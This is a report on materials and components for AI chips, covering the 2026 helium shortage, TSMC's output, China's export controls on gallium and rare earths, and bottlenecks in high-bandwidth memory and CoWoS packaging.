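Even a 70% increase in US helium exports was too small to replace Qatar's supply. The United States produced about 81 million cubic metres in 2025 and used most of it at home, so it exported at most about 40 million. The increase would add less than 28 million a year, under half of what Qatar had supplied. Chipmakers could still get enough because they need only a fifth of the world's helium and other users got less. A University of Chicago laboratory, for example, was offered half its usual amount.

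Contracts shielded the large chipmakers from most of the price increase, and several of them had more than one supplier. The memory maker SK Hynix said early in the war that there was "almost no chance" of the shortage affecting it, citing its stocks and its range of suppliers. Polar Semiconductor, a much smaller company, buys from three suppliers, but one of them rationed its deliveries, so even chipmakers were not guaranteed full supply. Polar was still planning to double its capacity.

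Gas companies kept investing in chipmaking. Air Liquide opened a plant near the Taiwanese port of Taichung on 27 March, partly to diversify the island's helium sources. Air Liquide and its rival Linde both reported double-digit growth in sales to electronics companies in the third quarter (Rhodes, 2026, *AI chip demand powers third-quarter growth at chemical, industrial gas makers*). Higher gas prices may explain some of this growth.

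### TSMC's output during the shortage

TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors, so its results are the best public evidence of whether the shortage slowed AI hardware. Its results for the third quarter of 2026 are the first useful ones. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so nearly all the wafers TSMC shipped that quarter were made after Qatar stopped deliveries.

TSMC's revenue for the quarter was $46.72 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). That was 41% more than the $33.10 billion TSMC (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier, and above the $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion that TSMC (2026) had forecast in July.

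Revenue can grow because a company sells more chips or charges more for each one. Schilling's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the quarter, counted as 30-centimetre discs. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives 4.085 million for the third quarter of 2025.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.10 billion | $46.72 billion | +41% |
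| Wafers shipped | 4.085 million | 4.476 million | +10% |
| Revenue per wafer | about $8,100 | about $10,400 | +29% |

Most of the growth therefore came from higher revenue per wafer, as TSMC raised prices and sold more of its expensive advanced wafers. But TSMC also shipped 13% more wafers than in the last quarter of 2025, the last full quarter before the war. A serious helium shortage would have reduced wafer shipments.

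The higher helium price didn't visibly hurt profits either. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.5% to 66.4% over the year. It fell slightly from the second quarter to the third, which Focus Taiwan attributes to the start of large-scale 2-nanometre production.

These figures rule out a large fall in TSMC's output, but the company might have made even more chips with normal helium supplies. Beating the July forecast is weak evidence against such a loss, because TSMC already knew about the shortage in July and would have allowed for any loss it expected. Its January forecast, made before the war, is a better comparison. TSMC then expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026. By October it expected about 44%, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包* (2026). But demand for AI chips was also stronger than expected, which could have hidden a modest loss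 from the helium shortage.

A chipmaker short of gas might also maintain its output of AI chips by making fewer other chips. Analysts cited by Business Today warned that a disruption lasting several months would force chipmakers to do this, and an analyst at Bloomberg Economics thought it possible, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC's total wafer shipments rose, so it probably didn't have to do this on a large scale, but it doesn't publish how many of its wafers become AI chips.

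Other companies' profits are harder to interpret. Samsung, which makes memory as well as processors, forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Profit could rise that much even if a helium shortage had reduced Samsung's output, because a shortage of memory chips raises their price.

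There have been no reports of a major production cut caused by a helium shortage. As of the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes of Washington University in St. Louis told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. Small or brief cuts could have gone unreported, especially at minor fabs that make older kinds of chips.

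### Supply in December 2026

The shortage continued in early December. Al-Kaabi said on 5 December that the two damaged LNG units would restart in the second half of 2029. Cabral (2026), in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, reports that another damaged plant at Ras Laffan, which turns gas into liquid fuels, would be running within weeks. When most of Qatar's helium will return depends on the strait rather than these repairs. Shipping there remained restricted, and QatarEnergy was extending force majeure on its other contracts a little at a time.

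Exports were recovering slowly. In October, QatarEnergy cancelled deliveries to the Italian power company Edison until the end of the year, bringing the number of LNG cargoes withheld since April to 38, according to EnterpriseAM's *Sharjah National Oil Corporation completes the first phase* (2026). Qatar expects to start the first unit of a large new LNG project in the first half of 2027, but its products would have to leave the Gulf by the same route.

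Chipmakers may still run short if their replacement supply depends on stockpiles. Some helium suppliers were drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns in October, according to CBS News. The suppliers don't publish how much is left. The US government sold the last of its own reserve in 2024. It added helium to its list of critical materials this October, which makes it easier for producers to get federal financing, but new plants will take time to build.

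Switching to American helium has also left Asian fabs dependent on another single source. CBS News reports that most US helium comes from one plant in Wyoming. An accident there would disrupt supply to the same companies that had just replaced Qatari helium, while there is less spare helium on the market.

TSMC doesn't seem to expect a shortage soon. It forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, the midpoint of which is about 58% higher than a year earlier. Its October revenue was up 59.7% in Taiwan dollars, according to the German stock-market site AktienCheck's *TSMC Aktie* (2026).

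### Neon in 2022 and quartz in 2024

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped purifying neon. They had made 45% to 54% of the world's chip-grade neon, based on company figures and estimates from the market research firm Techcet. Much of their raw gas came from Russian steelworks, which recover neon while separating oxygen from air.

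Chipmakers were better prepared than they would have been a decade earlier. Neon prices had risen about 600% after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, according to the US International Trade Commission, and the makers of lithography lasers had since found ways to use less neon. Fabs also had stocks. Spot prices still rose several-fold in 2022, and buyers turned to producers in China and South Korea. By October, SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from South Korean suppliers.

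No major chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon. But demand for phones and personal computers slumped in the second half of 2022, which gave neon buyers more time to find new suppliers. Memory makers also cut output because they couldn't sell all their chips, so a small loss from the neon shortage would be hard to find in the production figures for that period.

The quartz shock was much shorter. Hurricane Helene closed the operations of both quartz producers around Spruce Pine, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, in late September 2024. Sibelco, the larger of the two, found only minor damage to its plants and announced on 10 October that production had restarted. The Quartz Corp said that it and its customers had enough stock to prevent a shortage in the short or medium term. Solar manufacturers, which also need quartz crucibles, had too much capacity at the time, so they weren't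 competing hard for supplies.

The table compares the three shocks. High-purity quartz has no public market price, since producers sell it under private contracts.

| | Helium, 2026 | Neon, 2022 | High-purity quartz, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Closure of the Strait of Hormuz and strikes on Ras Laffan | Invasion of Ukraine | Hurricane Helene |
| Share of world supply lost | About a third | About half of chip-grade neon | 70–90%, by a newsletter's estimate of Spruce Pine's share |
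| Duration | Nine months so far | Months; buyers replaced much of the supply | About two weeks at the larger producer |
| Price | Spot price tripled by October | Spot price rose several-fold | No public price |
| What filled the gap | Stocks, recycling, US exports, cuts to other users | Stocks, lower use, Chinese and South Korean producers | Stocks |
| Effect on chip output | No major cut reported; TSMC's wafer shipments up 10% | No major stoppage reported | No cut reported |

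The helium shortage was a much larger shock than the quartz closure because it lasted far longer. It removed a third of supply for nine months, or 25% of a year's production. The quartz closure removed 70% to 90% of supply, the largest share of the three, but only for two weeks, or about 3% of a year's production. The uneventful recovery at Spruce Pine is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the mines closed for a year.

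A year-long closure at Spruce Pine could be harder to absorb than the neon or helium shortages. Any country with large air-separation plants can start recovering neon. Helium buyers could turn to a second major producer. Spruce Pine's quartz has no comparable second source, and every maker of silicon wafers needs quartz crucibles. Chipmakers could outbid solar companies for the remaining stocks, but once those ran out, their wafer suppliers would have to accept less pure quartz or produce fewer wafers.

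## What have government export controls on chip materials achieved?

War and weather caused the helium, neon and quartz shortages. Since 2023, China has deliberately restricted chip materials, which lets it choose which countries and users go short. Its controls have raised one material's price abroad to more than a hundred times the Chinese price, halted production at several suppliers and helped Beijing win a trade truce with Washington. There have been no reports of lost AI chip production.

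### China's controls since 2023

China began by restricting exports of gallium and germanium. From August 2023, exporters needed government approval for each shipment and had to disclose who would use the metal. Approval took 30 to 80 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *China restrictions on rare earths has caused pricing to double* (2024). The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had recently restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* interprets the licences as a warning in response.

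In December 2024, the United States added 140 Chinese semiconductor companies to its trade blacklist. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and barred companies in other countries from passing them on. The following month, China restricted exports of the technology for extracting gallium at alumina refineries.

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. On 9 October it announced much broader rules covering five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials and some goods made abroad. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in reply. He met President Xi in South Korea at the end of the month, and in November China suspended both the October rules and the ban on sales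 to the United States.

The truce did not stop China from banning exports of "dual-use" goods to Japan in January 2026, after the Japanese government suggested that it might intervene militarily in a conflict over Taiwan. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses.

| Measure | Start | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
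| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Rules of 9 October 2025 | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for Japan | January 2026 | In force |

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but China extended each by two months (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026; VOA, 2026). They now end at roughly the same time as the wider trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Chinese exporters still need licences to sell to American buyers.

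### How Announcement No. 61 was meant to work

Among the October rules, Announcement No. 61 had the longest reach, because it applied to companies outside China. Under the text in China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export:

- certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, or sputtering targets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value
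- listed rare-earth items made abroad with Chinese technology for refining, magnet-making or recycling
- listed items that originally came from China.

Under China's rule, a Japanese company would have needed Beijing's approval to sell a toolmaker in the Netherlands a $5,000 motor for a fab machine if the motor's magnets contained $5 worth of controlled Chinese dysprosium, or 0.1% of the motor's value. Similar American rules usually start at 10% or 25%. Because China's threshold was a share of value, a rise in the price of dysprosium would also have brought more goods under the rule.

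Each seller had to give the next buyer a written declaration of the Chinese rare-earth content. The motor company would have given one to the toolmaker, which would have checked whether its own product crossed the threshold.

The ministry planned to refuse licences for military uses. It would decide case by case on materials for AI research with potential military uses, and on materials for making or developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the equipment used to make either. "14 nanometres" names a generation of chipmaking technology. Newer generations have smaller numbers, and all the leading AI processors are well below 14. The layer count describes flash memory, which is used for storage. High-bandwidth memory stacks only a dozen or so chips, so the memory clause, read literally, would not have covered it.

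Finished processors were not on the list either, so the rule would have affected AI mainly through the machines and materials that fabs buy. Analysts in Caixin's *China's Latest Rare Earth Clampdown Will Hit Foreign Defense, Chip Firms Hard* (2025) expected it to affect ASML, Applied Materials, SK Hynix and Micron over the medium to long term.

In principle, these clauses would have let Beijing withhold rare earths from advanced chipmaking while still supplying carmakers, which is much closer to a limit aimed at AI than a general shortage. This selective approach would have depended on thousands of foreign companies tracing their materials and reporting the final use honestly. It went untested because China suspended the 0.1% rule on 7 November 2025, before it was due to start on 1 December.

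### Prices and shipments

The largest effect has been on the price of yttrium. In Europe, yttrium oxide cost about $6 a kilogram in January 2025 and $270 later that year, based on figures in *The world is running out of yttrium* (Jacobs). By November 2026 it cost about $1,150, while the Chinese price was $9.14, according to *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026). Dysprosium cost about 20 times as much abroad as in China, gallium 12 times and terbium 8 times.

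These price gaps are good evidence that the controls work. The yttrium gap barely existed before the controls, and if exporters could ship freely, they would buy yttrium in China and sell it in Europe until the two prices met.

China sent the United States 333 tonnes of yttrium products in the eight months before export licensing began and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*. Japan received 18 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Japanese buyers found more in South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, but total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes, according to 王 (2026), *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*. These figures imply that other countries replaced only about a fifth of the yttrium that China withheld from Japan.

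China can also restore supply quickly. Its exports of rare-earth magnets fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025, 74% less than in May 2024, but recovered to 5,952 tonnes in December, according to *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026).

Lifting a ban doesn't guarantee deliveries. China's gallium exports fell from about 5,300 kilograms in March 2026 to 3 kilograms in April, while its ban on sales to the United States was suspended. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen export av Ga och Ge i april* cites a metals dealer who could not tell whether the cause was policy, slow licensing or a temporary disruption. 王 writes that some Chinese suppliers hold back deliveries even when they have a licence, because they fear that a buyer will resell to a forbidden user.

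Shipments through third countries reduced the effect of the first controls. US imports of Chinese gallium fell to zero after 2023, but American companies kept buying from Japan, Germany and other countries. Japan's refiners got about 60% of their raw gallium from China and recovered the rest from scrap. After China banned resale to the United States, a Japanese refiner that sold to American customers risked losing its Chinese supply. CSIS argues that few would take that risk for such a small market.

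Taiwan may have a similar hidden dependence. Its economy ministry said in October 2025 that most of its rare-earth materials came from Europe, the United States and Japan, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it's still assessing impact of China rare earths curbs*. Three months later, China cut off supplies to Japan, one of those sources.

### Which factories stopped

Fabs need yttrium because the plasma in an etching machine eats away at the machine as well as the wafer, and particles that break off the worn parts ruin chips. Toolmakers prevent this by coating the parts with yttrium compounds. A fab whose supplier runs out of coating can keep etching for a while, but it will struggle to replace parts as they wear out.

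Most of the known stoppages so far have been at companies that make coatings and components. By February 2026, two North American coating makers had paused production, and one was turning away smaller and overseas customers to keep supplying large ones. In August, the head of Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku said the company had no yttrium to spare for coating materials it had planned to sell in China.

South Korean companies are struggling to build carbon-dioxide lasers because their Japanese lens supplier can't get germanium, the newspaper Electronic Times reported in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (2026). The supplier had about a year's stock at the start of 2026 and has almost none left. Customers who used to wait at most a year for parts may now wait three or four years. Carbon-dioxide lasers cut wafers, drill holes in the boards beneath chips and power the light source in EUV machines. AI processors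 contain hardly any germanium, but a long shortage could still delay the tools that make them.

Chipmakers have reported much less trouble. In February, Reuters found that yttrium and scandium shortages had not reduced chip output, but it reported a risk to 5G phone radio chips, which use scandium. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected. TSMC's rising wafer shipments also make a large loss unlikely. Still, TSMC is worried enough to be in early talks with suppliers about motors without rare earths, according to The Standard's *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (2026).

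Stockpiles have covered much of the gap in Chinese supplies, so chipmakers' good results don't prove that they can do without Chinese materials. The laser companies ran into trouble only after their lens supplier had used up a year's reserve. If yttrium stockpiles run out in the same way, machines would start arriving late and spare parts would become scarce in 2027. The Financial Times reported in October that Japan could run short within months. Japan's industry minister denied it, but the government keeps the size of its reserves secret.

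### What China gained by bargaining

China's controls have succeeded more clearly in negotiations. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. Some of that pressure reached the White House through businesses. Reuters reported in May 2026 that one large American manufacturer was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it couldn't get Chinese rare earths. US officials raised its case with Beijing.

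China's October 2025 rare-earth rules won concessions without causing much scarcity. Within about a month of their announcement, Trump had dropped his threat of a 100% tariff, and Washington had suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. In return, China suspended its rules for a year, before their most far-reaching part had taken effect. The two governments also traded tariff cuts and farm purchases, so it's impossible to say how much the rules achieved alone.

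China's ban caused severe scarcity in Japan but did not bring a quick settlement. In September, nine months after the ban, yttrium shipments were still close to zero and Japan was asking the United States to intervene.

The truce also did not stop the United States from tightening its chip controls. Days before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of AI chips in overseas data centres. Beijing said this broke the two leaders' understanding and threatened countermeasures. China's leverage therefore seems to have secured a pause in some American measures, but also to have pushed its customers to look for other suppliers.

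### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic film used in flexible screens. Companies had previously shipped these materials under general permits that lasted up to three years, and the new reviews could take 90 days. Japan cited security concerns, but South Korea called the change retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

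Japan seemed to have a very strong position. Estimates at the time gave its companies about 90% of the world market for photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and about 70% for the purest hydrogen fluoride. Japanese customs recorded no hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea in August 2019.

Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running on stockpiles and alternative supplies. The value of South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but the decline had started in December 2018 and came mainly from a slump in memory prices. The slump also made the shortage easier to survive, since memory makers had more chips than they could sell. Japan approved its first photoresist shipment after about five weeks and relaxed the photoresist rules in December 2019. It removed the remaining restrictions on the three materials in 2023, after relations improved.

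The lasting effect on suppliers differed sharply between materials. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to less than $10 million in 2020. The Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity hydrofluoric acid, and SK Materials began making hydrogen fluoride gas in 2020. Both companies already had expertise in chemicals, and the controls gave their customers a strong reason to test local products.

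Photoresist was much harder to replace, because each product is a secret recipe that a fab has to match to its own process. Japan still supplied more than three quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022, down from over 90% in 2018. Some of the new supply came from a Belgian plant partly owned by JSR, a Japanese company.

### Do controls destroy their own leverage?

Hydrogen fluoride is the best example for those who think export controls defeat themselves. On this view, a government that makes a material scarce and expensive abroad in effect subsidizes foreign companies to compete with its own. Customers who have been cut off once will also pay extra for a supplier they trust, so controls become less effective each time a government uses them.

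China's controls have prompted a similar response. S&P Global counts eight announced projects that could raise gallium capacity outside China from about 5 tonnes a year to 386 tonnes by 2030, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026). S&P Global expects germanium capacity to reach 126 tonnes. Australia and the United States have pledged more than $3.5 billion for critical minerals. Users are also finding ways to use less, and one optics company halved its germanium use in 18 months.

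In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to build AI supply chains that depend less on China. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel were founding partners. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported 22 signatories by June, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Qatar, which produces helium.

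So far, Pax Silica has produced mainly agreements rather than materials. On 15 November 2026, ten of its members signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure, with five proposed working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises doubts about how the United States would finance a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama.

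Members of the Pax Silica coalition control several of the inputs that a government would need to restrict to slow AI, and they have joined together to maintain the supply of those inputs. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the coalition, said governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

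One reply to the self-defeat argument is that new refining capacity takes so long to build that leverage can last for years. The table compares supply and demand outside China, in tonnes a year. The 2026 figures and the 2030 supply figure are S&P forecasts. The 2030 demand figure is that year's supply divided by the share of demand Kitco expects it to cover.

| | Gallium, 2026 | Gallium, 2030 | Germanium, 2026 | Germanium, 2030 |
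|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply outside China | 20 | 386 | 31 | 126 |
| Demand outside China | 698 | about 1,100 | 208 | about 260 |
| Shortfall | 678 | about 720 | 177 | about 140 |
| Shortfall as share of demand | 97% | 65% | 85% | 52% |

Even if every gallium project succeeds, the rest of the world would need slightly more from China in 2030 than it does now, because demand is growing so fast. S&P's figure for current capacity is far below the 120 tonnes that Schnebele lists. Much of Schnebele's total is at plants that have stopped producing gallium, and restarting them would narrow the gap.

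Projects outside China have also been delayed. The Greek company Metlen first planned to produce 50 tonnes of gallium a year by 2027 but has moved the target to 2028. In October 2023, just after China began requiring export licences, financing and engineering problems stalled a plan to recover gallium and germanium at a zinc smelter in Tennessee. China has made such projects harder by restricting extraction technology. One Chinese company, Sunresin, produces up to 90% of the special resin that captures gallium most cheaply, and industry sources told CSIS that its resin exports had stopped.

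Alternative supplies of heavy rare earths take even longer to build. These elements occur mixed together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a refinery has to repeat the separation many times to get a pure product. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate them. The Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with Australia's Lynas in 2011 to build an alternative, and received its first dysprosium and terbium from Malaysia in October 2025. Lynas doesn't plan to produce yttrium there until 2028. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026, but it came from a demonstration plant and the customer is still testing it.

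Investors in yttrium face the same risk of a price crash as investors in gallium. At $1,150 a kilogram, almost any yttrium refinery would be worth building, but at $9 few outside China could compete. When USA Rare Earth signed a 15-year sales contract in November, the buyer guaranteed minimum prices for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, but not for yttrium. Beijing can therefore discourage competitors by easing its controls from time to time, without giving the controls up.

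The controls may even strengthen China's position in processing. If Mitsui Kinzoku can't deliver coating materials, its Chinese customers have a reason to approve local ones. Foreign toolmakers might then start buying powder from China too, since, according to 王, some finished coating powders can leave the country without a licence.

Jack Bedder, founder of the consultancy Project Blue, told Reuters that the West could significantly reduce its dependence within five years but was much less likely to end it. Chipmakers could end their own dependence sooner by outbidding other users for the first yttrium and gallium from new plants, once those plants reach the purity that chipmaking requires. Makers of turbine coatings and infrared lenses would probably wait longer.

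## Which parts and materials are used mainly for AI chips?

Fabs use helium, neon and yttrium to make chips of every kind, so a shortage would affect phones and cars as well as AI. The inputs used most exclusively for AI are high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins it to the processor later in production. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, by value. They used only about 12% of advanced processor production. If HBM or packaging ran short, AI companies could therefore gain little extra supply by outbidding other industries.

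### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

Chip designers don't publish how many AI chips they make. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from each company's revenue and divides it by estimated chip prices. It then adds chips that the company has built but not sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that US export controls blocked in April 2025. Packaging takes place about eight weeks before a chip's sale, so the model counts most of the packaging and memory in the previous quarter. Two formulas convert chips into components:

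packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The packaging yield, the fraction of packages that work, appears in both formulas because a failed package wastes the memory attached to it. Suppose a company makes a million chips with 288 gigabytes of HBM each. If 15 packages fit on a wafer, 95% of them work and HBM costs $15 a gigabyte, the company needs about 70,000 packaging wafers and $4.5 billion of HBM.

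Epoch AI then compares this demand with world supply. For processor wafers, it starts from TSMC's published revenue, which included $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. For packaging, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity. For HBM, it uses the memory makers' sales, which were about $35 billion in 2025.

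This more detailed version of the method puts the four companies' share at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS packaging and 10% of advanced processor wafers. Other estimates are close. The market research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. The agreement on packaging is weaker evidence, because the website SemiWiki is a source for both the model's capacity figures and the estimates that Epoch AI checks the model against.

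Wrong assumptions about prices, yields or unsold stock could shift the results, especially for a single quarter. The model leaves out AI chips designed by Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, so AI's true share of HBM and packaging is probably higher. Its estimate for processor wafers also leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers.

The HBM share shows who bought the memory, but it can't show by itself that memory was scarce. Epoch AI measures supply by what the makers sold, not by what they could have made. Evidence of a shortage has to come from elsewhere, such as the makers' order books.

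### What packaging and HBM do

A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so HBM exchanges data with the processor through thousands of short connections. An ordinary circuit board can't hold such fine wiring. CoWoS therefore mounts the memory and processor on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has one large processor surrounded by six memory stacks, though one is a dummy in the most common version.

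Packages have grown quickly since then. The H100 had 80 gigabytes of HBM, and Nvidia's B300 has 288. TSMC now makes packages with up to 12 HBM stacks and plans up to 24 by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. By area, a packaging wafer fits at most 14 of today's largest interposers, but only 5 of the size planned for 2028. TSMC will therefore need many more packaging wafers to make the same number of packages, though each package will do far more computing.

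HBM also takes up a lot of memory-making capacity. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio is heading towards four. A memory maker that switches a production line to HBM therefore gives up about three bits of ordinary memory for every bit of HBM it gains. This is one reason phones and computers have become more expensive.

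Packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer or memory capacity. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. The forecasts for the end of 2026 are from TrendForce, as reported in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, and those for 2028 are from Taiwanese press reports cited in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*.

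| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | TechSoda |
| 2027 (forecast) | At least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 (forecast) | 260,000 | TecnoAndroid |

Processor and memory fabs take longer because the company first has to build a cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it takes more than five years to develop a technology and bring it to volume production. TSMC can be much quicker when the process already works. In October 2026 it announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

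### How the bottleneck moved

From late 2024 to early 2025, packaging was the input that limited total output. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. The designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added machines. Some capacity for older types of package may have gone unused.

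Memory then became the main problem. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. The rise came partly from new chips with more memory and partly from a US ban on HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled heavily before the ban. Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks that month, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

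The ban is a useful test of limiting a part made for AI. The share of the world's HBM bought by companies other than the four designers fell from about 36% in the quarter before the ban took full effect to about 15% in the next. The American designers bought what China no longer could, so the ban changed who got the memory without clearly reducing the number of AI chips. A limit meant to slow AI everywhere would have to cap total production or sales.

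Customers are trying to reserve memory years ahead. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Long-term contracts cover more than half of the company's total capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and EUV machines.

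In August, SK Hynix committed $38.1 billion to new plants at Yongin and Cheongju (Lilly, 2026, *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs*). It aims to finish the first cleanroom at Yongin by February 2027 (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). It has also brought forward the schedule for the whole Yongin site by 12 years, but says even this won't meet demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). It expects the shortage to last through 2030.

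In 2026, processor wafers became scarce too. Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved their newest AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which had been used mainly for phone and personal computer chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of these wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which also covers 5-nanometre wafers but leaves out the other chips in AI servers. Still, 3-nanometre wafers seem to be quickly changing from a widely shared input into one used mainly for AI.

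AI companies can get more of these wafers by displacing phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers planned for phones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. The chips would still need memory and packaging. Fewer phone wafers will be available by 2027, partly because phone makers are moving to 2-nanometre chips.

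In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to $60–64 billion. Besides the fab it announced in October, it plans to start making 3-nanometre chips at another Tainan fab in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of that year and in Japan in 2028. It also expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Even so, Wei said in October that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

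Sources disagree about how much packaging still matters. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing. But in July, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Both can be right, because TrendForce expected the gap between packaging supply and demand to shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026, which would still leave some customers waiting. TSMC also has little reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can fill, so packaging and wafers are likely to stay scarce together.

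When several components are this scarce, a limit on any one of them would soon reduce chip output. If HBM were the only bottleneck, a small limit on packaging would remove spare capacity without reducing output.

### Build-up film and glass cloth

The interposer sits on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the server's main circuit board. The substrate's many layers of copper wiring spread out the connections, because a chip's contacts are only micrometres apart and the circuit board's can be millimetres apart. Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF), described in Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026*, insulates these layers from one another. Its maker, the Japanese company Ajinomoto, reportedly has at least 95% of the market.

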